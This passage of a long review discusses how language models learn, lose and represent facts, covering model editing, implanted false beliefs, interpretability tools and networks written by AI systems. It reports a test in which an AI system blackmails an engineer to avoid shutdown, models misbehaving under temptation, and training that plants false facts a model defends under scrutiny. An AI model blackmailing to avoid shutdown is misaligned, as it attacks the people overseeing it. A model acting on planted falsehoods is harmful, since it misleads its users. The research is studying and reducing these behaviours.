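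Newer methods still have this problem. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for three methods on 100 of these edits. AlphaEdit, the method that tries to protect a chosen set of keys, got 21% of the logical consequences right and 48% of the questions that build on the new answer, such as those about the siblings' professions. None of the three methods correctly answered any question that identified the subject through another fact, for example as "the founder of Paisley Park Records".

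Some of these tests are easier than they look, because the right answer appears in the text of the edit and the model can repeat it. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) separates those questions from the rest and adds a second set of tests about invented people and well-known things. In one test, the new fact is that Adam Jacobson was born in the U.S., and the model has to name the currency of the country where he was born. The table gives the percentage of right answers. The last column comes from a different small model.

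| | Answer appears in the new text | Answer does not appear | Invented people, well-known things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 11.6 | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| New text in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 | 63.1 |
| Ordinary training on the text | 76.0 | 7.8 | 12.0 |
| MEMIT, a successor to ROME | 17.0 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 | 64.0 |

Ordinary training taught the model to repeat the new text but almost nothing about what the text implied. A lack of knowledge about the other facts involved doesn't explain this, because in the last column the model could already answer about 91% of direct questions such as "What is the currency of the United States?"

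PropMEND trains a second network to reshape weight updates so that the edited model can answer questions about the consequences of a new fact. Its success shows that a weight update can produce the right consequences, but the second network mostly learned the kinds of consequence it was trained on. A larger version with more training scored 98.5% on familiar kinds and only 17.8% when both the things and the relations were new. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) cites a similar problem, the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" may fail to answer that B is A.

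A model may also have a fact in its weights but retrieve it at the wrong point in its computation. The models in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) memorized new statements about which country Sydney is in, but couldn't reliably name that country's capital. When the researchers moved the memorized representation to a different place inside the model, performance improved immediately. One possible reason is that the model had worked out the country only after passing the layers that look up capitals, so it could name the country but couldn't use it to find the capital.

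It also isn't always clear what should follow from a new fact. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) points out that some edits have many unknown consequences. A model that learns that gravity weakens with the cube of distance could change the length of the year, or it could assume that something else keeps the year the same. The edited sentence alone isn't enough to decide which answer a test should count as correct.

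### A colour that spreads to sand and skin

Training can also change answers that have no logical connection with the new text. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, each containing one of twelve keywords. One text describes a fantastical world in which people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

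The researchers measured this spread, which they call priming, with a ratio:

priming score = average over test prompts of (probability of the keyword after training ÷ probability before)

If training raised the probability of "vermilion" from 0.01% to 1% after every test prompt, the score would be 100. The best predictor of the score was the probability the model gave the keyword in its own text before training. Priming usually followed when that probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and there was very little priming above that. This pattern held for three families of models, and three exposures to a text were enough to produce it. Texts about colours affected other answers about colours much more than answers about countries or jobs.

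Rewriting a text so that it led up to the surprising word more gradually cut priming by a median of 75% in the model PaLM-2. Cancelling the largest 8% of the weight changes cut priming by 96% and left the model's memory of the text mostly intact. When Sun and colleagues instead kept only the largest 15% of the changes, the model still remembered the text and still showed priming. Either the largest changes or the smaller ones could therefore preserve the text, so it is not stored in only one of these parts. The researchers could not explain why surprising words cause more priming.

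Updating one fact in a language model can make it wrong about others it previously had right. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) followed chains of connected facts from a single updated fact and found correct answers that had become wrong up to five links away. These distant errors were more persistent in larger models.

### How facts are learned and lost

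Learning a fact also depends on abilities that serve many other facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with about 44 million weights, on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and the tests used new wordings. The models learned in three stages. They first picked up general statistics quickly, such as which birthplaces were common. For a long time afterwards, they did no better than someone who knew only those statistics, and this plateau lasted longer when there were more people to learn. They then began to learn which attributes belonged to which person.

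During the plateau, the models were learning to direct attention to the person's name at the point where they predict an answer. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed this stage, the plateau disappeared. So learning the first fact about an individual involves developing attention patterns that later facts can reuse. As soon as the models knew facts about people in their training set, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people they had never encountered.

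When language models trained on biographies were trained further on new people, they quickly lost facts about the old ones. Most of the loss came in the first few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new people. Attention patterns hardly changed, and a simple feed-forward network with no attention showed the same kind of loss. Zucchet and colleagues therefore think that new facts corrupt old ones mainly in the feed-forward blocks. Mixing old biographies into the new training helped the models recover but did not prevent the initial drop.

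In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on a sequence of twenty invented facts, such as that zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Each round of training started from the weights the previous round had produced. In one condition, the model saw the same statement repeatedly in two formats. In the other, it saw 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

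The test questions required the model to use a fact as well as state it. One question was whether a vessel made of zorvathine would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under strict marking, replying only that zorvathine melts below −10 °C earned no credit. After the twentieth fact, a model that had learned from repeated statements answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly, compared with 46% for one that had learned from varied examples. With a second set of facts, the scores were 3% and 37%.

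Under more lenient marking, the original model got 4% right without the relevant fact and 91% with the fact in its prompt. A fairer comparison uses the strict marking and the model that had already learned all twenty facts from varied examples. On questions that required it to apply a fact or combine it with others, that model got about 46% right from memory and 77% with the fact in its prompt. So it could still reason with most of the facts when given them, but often couldn't retrieve them from memory.

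How well the model retained a fact depended almost entirely on how it was taught later facts. When it learned ten later facts from repeated statements, it correctly answered 8 to 9% of questions about the original fact, regardless of how it had learned that fact. When the later facts came with varied examples, it correctly answered 44 to 48%. Repeated statements also changed the weights more, which may account for part of the difference.

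The model often retained a trace of a fact it could no longer use. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact. Training had raised the probability the model gave to the fact's statement, and a median of 69% of that increase remained. About 69% of the wrong answers in these cases contained material from a fact learned later. This suggests that later facts can block access to earlier ones without erasing them, though O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the lost answers could be recovered.

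If overlapping keys cause new updates to disturb earlier facts, it might help to make each update respond to different directions from the earlier ones. O'Neill and colleagues cut the overlap by more than half this way, but accuracy on earlier facts was 47%, compared with 44% without the remedy, a difference too small to show a benefit. The overlap had been tiny to begin with. Twenty rounds of training on varied examples also lowered the average score on a mixed set of mathematics, general-knowledge and formatting questions from 81% to 62%, so the losses went well beyond the invented facts.

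### Implanted facts that a model defends

With enough varied text, models can learn a false fact along with many of its consequences. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One set treated 450°F as the normal temperature for baking a cake, instead of the usual 350°F.

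The model trained on documents used the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven and when it estimated a bakery's maintenance budget, though the false fact did not appear in the budget question. Models that got the fact from a convincing prompt did this too, but they tended to abandon the fact when told to scrutinize their beliefs or when another model argued against them. The document-trained models mostly kept it. AlphaEdit did poorly on tests of whether models applied the fact more widely. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a way to train models to accept facts supplied in their prompts. This worked better than prompting alone, but these models were still more likely to abandon the facts under pressure than models trained on documents.

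The variety of the documents made the difference. Slocum and colleagues also trained models on the same number of texts, 40,000, but these were all paraphrases of a description of the false fact. These models did about as well on direct questions but much worse on distant consequences. A model can therefore learn to state a fact without learning to use it widely.

Obvious falsehoods were harder to implant. A model trained on the inverse-cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text containing it. The researchers also looked for a single direction in the activations that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. They found none for the most plausible falsehoods, including three of the five about events before the model's training data ended, but they found one for most of the others. They note that finding such a direction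 does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves the falsehood, since a probe could be detecting quirks of style in the invented documents.

Training a model on documents can change what it does as well as what it says. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a Claude model on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, and on stories about AI systems behaving well. In a fictional test where an AI system can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

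In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs across three tests that tempted it to do so. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations only lowered the rate to 15%. When the examples also contained good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of them brought it to about 1%. A set one twenty-eighth the size of that larger one worked equally well, though it contained only conversations in which the assistant advised people about their own dilemmas. It would be accurate to say that the model learned to give good advice about dilemmas, but that description leaves out the change that mattered most to the researchers, which was that the model itself misbehaved less often.

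### Does a belief depend on its links to others?

One response to these results is holism, the view that what a belief means depends partly on its connections with other beliefs, so that no belief is a separate item. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that people test statements against experience in groups rather than one at a time. Someone who opens the refrigerator and sees no keys can conclude that the keys aren't there or suppose that they are behind the milk, depending on what else they believe. This point about evidence becomes a point about meaning if, as Quine also held, what a statement means depends on which experiences would count for or against it. The belief that the keys are in the refrigerator would then get its meaning partly from its connections with beliefs about keys, refrigerators and much else.

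Stich's well-known 1983 example is Mrs. T, an elderly woman with severe memory loss who could still say that President McKinley had been assassinated but did not know whether he was dead or what an assassination was. It seems wrong to say that she still believed he had been assassinated. The models that Liu and colleagues trained in the ordinary way are a milder case. They could repeat that Adam Jacobson was born in the U.S. and could name the country's currency, but they usually could not combine the two facts.

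The strongest form of holism is hard to accept. If a belief's content depended on all its connections to other beliefs, two people who knew different things about refrigerators could never share the belief that the keys are in the refrigerator, and learning anything would change every belief a person had. Holists can say that only some connections matter, but then they need a principled way to choose them, and Quine's own arguments cast doubt on whether there is one.

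Others reply that a cause can be local even when its effects are wide. If a railway worker moves one set of points, every train that passes may end up in a different town. Which town depends on the whole network of track, but the worker changed only one place. Similarly, in the experiment with invented people, adding a short text to the prompt was enough to produce many more right answers about consequences, and an experimenter could undo the change by deleting the text. The Sydney experiment also supports this view, because moving one representation was enough to make a memorized fact useful for further reasoning.

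There is some evidence that a fairly simple change to the weights can also have wide effects. Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts with updates that had the same simple form as a ROME edit in each weight matrix they changed. These updates needed ten passes through the documents to produce results comparable to a larger update's. But such training usually changes matrices in many layers, so a simple update need not be confined to one place.

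Holism and the reply are compatible, because holism is about what makes a change count as learning a particular fact, while the reply is about what physically produced the change. The results with repeated statements and paraphrases favour holism, since the models could state a fact but lacked many of the connections that normally go with believing it. The prompt and Sydney experiments favour the reply. The traces that O'Neill and colleagues found give some support to both, since part of what a model learned about a fact can survive, but whether the model can use it depends on what it learned later. The blackmail results favour neither, because Kutasov and colleagues measured behaviour and did not look for the weights responsible.

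Propositional modularity requires separate causes, and wide effects alone don't refute it. One could test it directly by taking a model that has learned where the keys are and what follows from that, and looking for a small part of the weight update whose removal makes the model lose both. If the model still answered that the keys were cold after it had stopped answering that they were in the refrigerator, the consequences would have their own storage. Even if both disappeared together, a linking description would still have to mention the rest of the network, because the same change to another model's weights might have nothing to do with keys.

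## Why a complete description of a learned change may be long and uninformative

If the sentence "It learned that the keys are in the refrigerator" leaves out part of what an update did, the complete list of weight changes leaves out nothing. But nobody could learn much from reading eight billion numbers. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that there may be no cure for this, in networks or in brains, because a shorter description that still works may not exist. Their argument has three premises:

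1. Understanding a system requires a compact description of it. People who build networks feel that they understand the code that defines and trains one, which can be under 100 lines long. They don't feel that they understand the millions of weights that come out.
2. The weights of a capable network contain information about the world, and most of that information does not compress. An adult knows that balloons are rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that the one in a famous song is red. None of these facts follows from the others, and people know about roughly 30,000 categories of object.
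3. The design of a network, the goal of its training and its learning procedure all fit into a few equations and a few pages of code.

They conclude that, at least for now, researchers can understand how a network learns but not what the learning produces. They expect the same to be true of brains, and suggest that neuroscientists ask how the brain "learns to work" instead of how it works.

Two games illustrate the second premise. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a short way to judge a position in Go, although people have long tried to write instruction books for it. A few good rules for Go also help less than they seem to, because much of the skill lies in the many minor rules they leave out. Lillicrap and Kording think the brain may be even harder to describe than Go.

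They also doubt that a brain can be summarized the way a gas can. Nobody can list the position of every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure describe the gas well enough to make accurate predictions. They argue that this works because the atoms are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of the animal's whole life.

The third premise is less secure for brains than for networks. Lillicrap and Kording point out that the genome limits how much information the brain's inborn design can contain, but the limit they give is six billion bits, or 750 megabytes, which is not compact. Their argument therefore depends on their further claims that the genome is highly redundant and that most genes don't encode anything about the brain.

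### Short descriptions that don't help

Skilled play in Go has no description that is both short and usable without an enormous amount of computation. A few lines of code can specify perfect play by searching every possible continuation and choosing the move with the best result that the opponent can't prevent, but no computer could ever finish that search. The weights of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned only by playing against itself, also have a short and exact description in principle, which consists of the rules of Go, the training code and the starting point for the random numbers. Neither description would help anyone see why a particular move is good.

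A short description can also be uninformative. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, compare Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of planetary observations to three laws, with a stenographer who copies the same observations in shorthand. Both shorten the record, but only Kepler's version improves understanding, which Queloz and Beckmann take to be a mental model of how the parts of a subject are related. On their account, compression is a by-product of understanding, because people with such a model don't need to store separately what they can predict.

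Queloz and Beckmann explain the human preference for a few simple principles partly by social needs. People have to show others that they understand something, often in a short conversation, and they have to teach it. A system trained only to predict doesn't have to do either, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated for people to follow.

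If they are right, the first premise is partly about teaching and conversation, and a long description could still be useful. A street atlas of a large city has hundreds of pages, but anyone can use it to find a route. A researcher might similarly use a long linking description to look up the effect of a particular intervention. But an atlas works because each page makes sense without most of the others. If every entry in a description depended on every other entry, nobody could look anything up. A lack of separable parts, which Ramsey and colleagues expected of distributed networks, is therefore a bigger obstacle than length.

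### One birth date, described five ways

One new fact may have a short description even if nobody can briefly describe everything a network knows, just as many encyclopedia entries fit on a page although the whole encyclopedia doesn't. Knowledge about balloons needs a long description only because it consists of many short facts.

Suppose that a model learns that an invented woman, Ada Holm, was born on 14 March 1952. A century has about 36,525 days, so specifying one of them takes about 15 bits (log₂ 36,525 ≈ 15.2), or 15 yes-or-no questions. Suppose also that the update changes a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and that, as in a ROME edit, every row of the change is a multiple of one vector.

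| Description | Length | What it explains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content: the date | 15 bits, if the reader knows whose birth date it is | Which answer is new | Everything about the weights |
| Physical: every entry | 16.8 million numbers | Which weights changed, and how to undo it | What any of the changes is for |
| Physical: two vectors | 8,192 numbers | That the update responds to one input direction and adds one output direction | What the two directions stand for |
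| Training recipe | A few lines, given the starting weights | Why these numbers resulted, and how to get the numbers for another date | How the numbers produce the answer |
| Linking: "When the pattern for Ada Holm comes in, add the pattern that later layers turn into 14 March 1952" | One sentence, given a way to find the two patterns | Why the answer is new | Effects on people whose patterns overlap with hers |

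At 16 bits per number, the two vectors take 131,072 bits, more than 8,000 times as many as the date. Nearly all the extra bits specify which directions this model uses for Ada Holm's name and for the date, not when she was born. Those directions depend on the model's random starting weights and on everything it has learned since.

Someone who has the model doesn't need most of those bits, because they can run the name through it and record the resulting pattern. So the update may have a short description relative to the network, even though describing it from scratch takes many bits. The sentence about her birthday is also short only for readers who already know English and the calendar.

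Lillicrap and Kording value recipes because people can vary them. Anyone with this training recipe could change the date in the training sentence and obtain the corresponding weights. To get those weights exactly, they would also have to reproduce the order of the training examples, the random numbers and the way the computer rounds.

Unlike this one, an ordinary update changes many matrices and can have side effects as arbitrary as describing skin as vermilion. A full description would have to list those side effects too. The argument about compression concerns everything a network knows rather than what one lesson adds, so it doesn't settle whether such updates have short descriptions relative to their networks.

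### Bits per weight

Researchers have measured how much information a weight can hold on average. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and counted the bits in the facts that the models could later produce. The models stored about 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. This figure includes any information that helps the model predict the strings, whereas the earlier one includes only facts the model can state.

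Morris and colleagues found that storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 increased measured capacity only slightly, from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight. A complete physical description of a network stored at 16 bits per weight includes all 16, even though more than three quarters of that space holds no recoverable data.

At 2 bits per weight, a birth date uses about as much capacity as eight weights provide, but it isn't necessarily stored in eight particular weights. The capacity figure is an average, the total amount stored divided by the number of weights, so it would be the same whether each fact had its own few weights or every fact was spread over the whole network. The four-weight layer in the earlier example stored two facts, an average of two weights per fact, but each fact used all four weights.

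### The case for explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also link understanding to compression but reach a more hopeful conclusion. A network that answers new questions correctly must have learned regularities in its training data. Regularities allow a description to be shorter than a list of everything observed, just as an equation and a starting position can replace a table of a pendulum's positions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore hold that a network's internal mechanism contains an implicit explanation of its answers, which researchers can try to extract.

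Some researchers set a strict standard under which an explanation must give the same answers as the network, and its intermediate steps must match the network's activations at each layer. A complete copy of the network would meet this standard perfectly, so the standard is useful only together with their other requirement, that an explanation compress the network's behaviour in a way that helps people understand it. They note that compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file isn't obviously easier to understand than the original.

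Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", the further claim that people can understand the algorithms behind a network's correct answers to new questions. They present it as a conjecture and argue that research into the mechanisms of networks can't succeed unless it is true. Researchers therefore have a reason to hope it is true, but this argument isn't evidence for it. The better support is that researchers have found genuine algorithms inside some networks, though Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks also memorize answers and rely on collections of faulty shortcuts.

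Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree with Lillicrap and Kording less than they seem to. The argument from regularities doesn't apply to Ada Holm's birth date, because the date can't be worked out from anything else the model has learned. The model has to store those 15 bits. The machinery that retrieves dates is regular, though. It includes attention patterns that, as Zucchet and colleagues found, a model learns once and then uses for many people. A good account of how a model learned the date might therefore consist of one description of this machinery, which serves for every such fact, and a short entry for Ada Holm. Lillicrap and Kording are probably right that nobody can shorten the full set of entries by much, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi could still be right about the machinery.

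### Standard methods on a chip that engineers understand

If researchers fail to find a compact description, their methods may be at fault. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this possibility in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that has about 3,500 transistors and that engineers understand completely. They used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

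"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors aren't dedicated to that game. They help with basic operations that only that game happened to depend on at that point. A researcher who found the same pattern in a brain might mistakenly call them Donkey Kong transistors.

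Other analyses found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the pixel on the screen. None of the methods produced the description an engineer would give, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form parts that add or store numbers, and those parts carry out a program's instructions.

The standard methods missed a compact description of this chip that does exist, so their failure to find one in a brain or a language model is weak evidence that there isn't one. The experiment is also a reason to be cautious about neurons that appear to hold single facts in language models, since a part can look specialized just because the experimenter tested only a few tasks. But losing one transistor often stops a chip completely, while losing one neuron rarely has a noticeable effect on a brain, so experiments that remove parts may be more informative in brains than they were in the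 chip.

### Writing weights without training

Lillicrap and Kording said their view would be too pessimistic if there were a good "intermediate language" for describing how trained networks work. People could use such a language to directly write powerful networks for recognizing images or playing Go, with no learning procedure. In November 2026 several groups had AI systems try to write weights in this way.

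In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network, without any tools, and it recognized that the network played Breakout. It also wrote small game-playing networks that beat ones trained for 100 million steps. According to a later study, these included networks for Go on a 9 by 9 board, which has less than a quarter of the intersections of a full board. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, cautions that some of the group's eight experiments cover thousands of trials, while others rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems.

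In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) argues that a good human researcher could do everything the AI system did. The Breakout network's inputs were labelled and matched the squares of the game's grid, so three lines of code can turn the first layer's weights into a revealing picture. That makes the AI system less impressive, but it strengthens the case that these small networks have descriptions people can use.

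Takehi and colleagues also had Astra change 0.016% of the weights of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains that 93% of the original model's answers had run into the length limit, and that the edit worked by stopping the model from repeating itself. Astra did not write any mathematics into the model. A standard optimization method did the same job by changing an eighth as many weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a similar fix produced the largest gain. A model with 27 billion weights raised one setting throughout its own network, ran out of space less often and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate. Both changes can be described briefly because they are simple.

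Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, tested whether AI systems could write networks to play 20 unpublished families of games. The systems read each game's source code and had to write a network that could play new levels. When they had to use a fixed design, the best system's networks won 56% of the time, while ordinary programs by the four strongest systems won 97 to 100%. When those four could design their own networks, the networks won 68 to 90%. But 93% of the weights in these networks were exactly zero, and most of the others were small whole numbers or powers of two. Lehmann calls them programs in network form. The experiment's rules, which banned fitting and search, favoured such designs. A system that can write these networks can't necessarily describe the kind that training produces.

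Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had AI agents write transformers for 13 tasks with known algorithms, such as sorting and multiplication. Every run with the strongest agent got all 2,000 new examples right. To find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, its network uses three neurons 1,000 times. Each time, they replace the pair with the difference between the two numbers and the smaller of the two. Starting from 48 and 18, the pairs are (30, 18), (12, 18), (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and (6, 0). After that the pair stops changing, and its first number, 6, is the answer.

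They also tested whether short descriptions of the networks were adequate. One session of the agent described each network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session rebuilt the network from that text alone. The rebuilt algorithmic networks all scored 100%, but this is weak evidence because the agent could solve these tasks without a description. The network sizes are stronger evidence. The rebuilt networks had on average 1.7 times as many weights as the originals, while networks that the agent wrote without the description had about 2,000 times as many.

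The results were worse where nobody knows an algorithm. The best network for judging whether a sentence is positive or negative relies on 1,515 word patterns and a crude rule for words like "not". For recognizing paraphrases, the written networks did worse than always giving the most common answer. For images, an agent wrote an 865-line program that picks out features such as edges and curves. Mehta and colleagues then fitted a simple model to predict activity in people's brains from those features. The model did as well as AlexNet, a trained image-recognition network, in the early visual areas, but worse in later areas, which respond to things like faces and places. Mehta and colleagues regard writing, rather than training, networks with many levels of features as an unsolved problem.

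So far, AI systems have met the test for tasks near the tic-tac-toe end of the scale, but not for image recognition or the full game of Go. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Kim reports a larger written model that fits the division Lillicrap and Kording proposed between compact principles and bulky data. An AI system wrote a compact program that filled 97% of a language model's storage with bulky statistics from 31.8 billion tokens of text, and ordinary training produced the rest.

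The test is also incomplete, because writing a network that sorts numbers doesn't explain how a trained network sorts them, since two networks can do the same job in different ways. To describe what a network had learned, an intermediate language would have to let people translate trained networks into it, as well as write new networks in it.

The clearest case of a describable change to a language model is one that was described before it was made. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI agent write exact arithmetic into small language models as extra neurons and attention heads, which stay inactive unless a prompt has the right form. The modified models correctly multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits, although the agent could run them only on numbers of up to 6 digits. Ordinary training with the same number of examples got at most 2.1% right at the lengths where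 the original model failed. In the strictest check, on about a million tokens of unrelated text, adding several such abilities at once did not change the model's predictions at all.

The agent's reports on its addition circuits also make it possible to predict where the circuits may fail. A column whose digits sum to 9 passes on any carry it receives, so in 55,555 + 44,445 the carry from the last column travels through all the others. Each circuit uses only a limited number of preceding columns, so a long enough run of these columns can make it give a wrong answer, even though it answered every test problem correctly. A good linking description should provide predictions like this, which come from the mechanism and not from observed mistakes.

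But the agent knew what it was supposed to write, and the circuits respond only to a fixed form of question. A description of what ordinary training changed has to come from the weights or the model's behaviour.

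## Reading a model's learned changes out in words

Ordinary training doesn't produce a description of what the model learned, so researchers have built tools meant to write one. Some read the model's activations, and others read the weight update itself. Activations are easier to study because researchers can choose the text and watch the network respond. But a change in the weights affects the activations only on text that triggers it. For example, a model that has just learned that the car keys are in the refrigerator may process a soup recipe almost exactly as it did before.

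### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores more features than it has neurons, a researcher needs some way to separate them before naming them. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that attempts this. It turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from the list:

f = ReLU(Eh + b)  rebuilt h = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the matrix D has length 1 and gives the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of f shows how active that feature is. Training adjusts E, D, b and c over a huge number of activation vectors to make this total small:

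(squared distance between h and the rebuilt h) + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The researcher chooses λ. A larger value makes the list sparser and the rebuilt vector less accurate.

This procedure doesn't name the features, so researchers usually show another language model the passages in which a feature is most active and ask it for a label, such as "household keys". They then test the label by having a model use it to predict where the feature will be active in new passages. Accurate predictions show that the label fits the feature's activity.

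In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features in transformers with random weights, then labelled those features automatically. The labels scored about as well as those for trained models, so a good score doesn't show that a network has learned anything. This can happen because text itself has structure. A random network still gives "keys" a different vector from "milk", and an autoencoder can pick up that difference.

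The choice of λ also affects which features a researcher finds. If a feature is present with strength a and doesn't overlap with any other, the total above is smallest when the autoencoder assigns it a strength of a − λ/2, or zero if a is less than λ/2. With λ at 0.4, a feature of strength 1 gets 0.8, and a feature of strength 0.15 gets zero. A researcher could therefore miss a newly learned fact that adds only a little to the activations.

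The penalty can also produce the wrong features. Suppose a model has one direction for keys and another, at right angles to it, for things made of metal, and that both have strength 1 whenever keys come up. With a separate feature for each direction, the penalty is 2λ. A single "metal keys" feature halfway between the two directions rebuilds the same vector with strength √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. Training will tend to produce the combined feature, and the remaining "metal" feature will be active for spoons but not for keys. Someone reading the labels could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent keys as metal.

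Researchers disagree about how much these problems matter. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's wider move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and introduces a new version of them. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that sparse autoencoders are unnecessary because a model's own neurons are mostly understandable. Much of the evidence that neurons are too mixed to interpret came from an early image model, InceptionV1. Cammarata attributes the mixing to that model's architecture and reports that after ordinary improvements, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer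 are easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis.

### Comparing a model before and after training

A list of features describes what a model represents, but the model learned most of this long before the training being studied. To isolate what that training changed, researchers can run the model from before and after it on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other.

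Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 33 models that had each been taught one narrow lesson, such as false facts about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice. They took 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the lesson and averaged the activation differences in a middle layer over the first five tokens. To put the average difference into words, they inserted it into a prompt that makes a model name the word a vector stands for. They also added it to the trained model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. With the difference added, a model trained on false baking facts began writing about how to bake a cake when they asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

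An AI agent then used this material to work out what each model's training had been about. Other agents could only chat with the models.

| What the agent had | Questions it could ask | Found the broad aim | Scored at least 4 out of 5 on details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The broad aim is often just a topic, such as baking. A description gets a higher score only if it includes the specific change, such as that the model now believes cakes should bake at 450°F.

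The traces are easy to read because the training was so narrow. If every training text is about baking, a model can do better on all of them by always favouring baking. When Minder and colleagues removed this constant bias from three models, the models got worse at predicting their training texts, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary web text. Mixing unrelated text into the training weakened the traces. When half the text was unrelated, no agent could reliably identify even the topic, yet Slocum and colleagues used the same proportion and still implanted false facts that their model went on to defend. Training a model to be a general chat assistant left few or no traces. The method therefore works best on narrow lessons, which are unlike most of what commercial models learn.

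### Models that answer questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models, called oracles, to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. A researcher could ask a question in ordinary words and get back a sentence instead of a list of words. One model they examined had learned a game in which it gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named both the game and the word, "tree", from that model's activations.

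These readers are hard to trust and test. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes false answers and answers too vague to be proved false. It also describes a subtler problem called text inversion. Activations carry a lot of information about the text that produced them, so an oracle may reconstruct that text and answer from it alone. Its answer could then be right without revealing anything about what the model was doing.

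To discourage this, Bauer and colleagues had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. They then trained their oracle to answer the question from the activations of the first part. Along with other changes, this raised the oracle's score on their tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. The oracle still often makes things up, but asking it repeatedly helps. In the secret-word game, a single answer was right 47% of the time. When the researchers accepted a word only if at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94% of the accepted words were right, but only 19% of cases produced an accepted word.

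An oracle can describe what a model is representing at one moment, but that may have nothing to do with a recent lesson. If the model isn't processing anything about keys, its activations may contain no sign that it has learned where the keys are. The weights always contain the lesson, but a weight update is a list of numbers with no text describing what was learned.

### Training a reader on known lessons

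Researchers can teach each of many copies of a model one known thing to get a set of weight updates, each with a correct description. They can then train a weight-update reader to produce the description from the update, and test it on updates that weren't in its training data.

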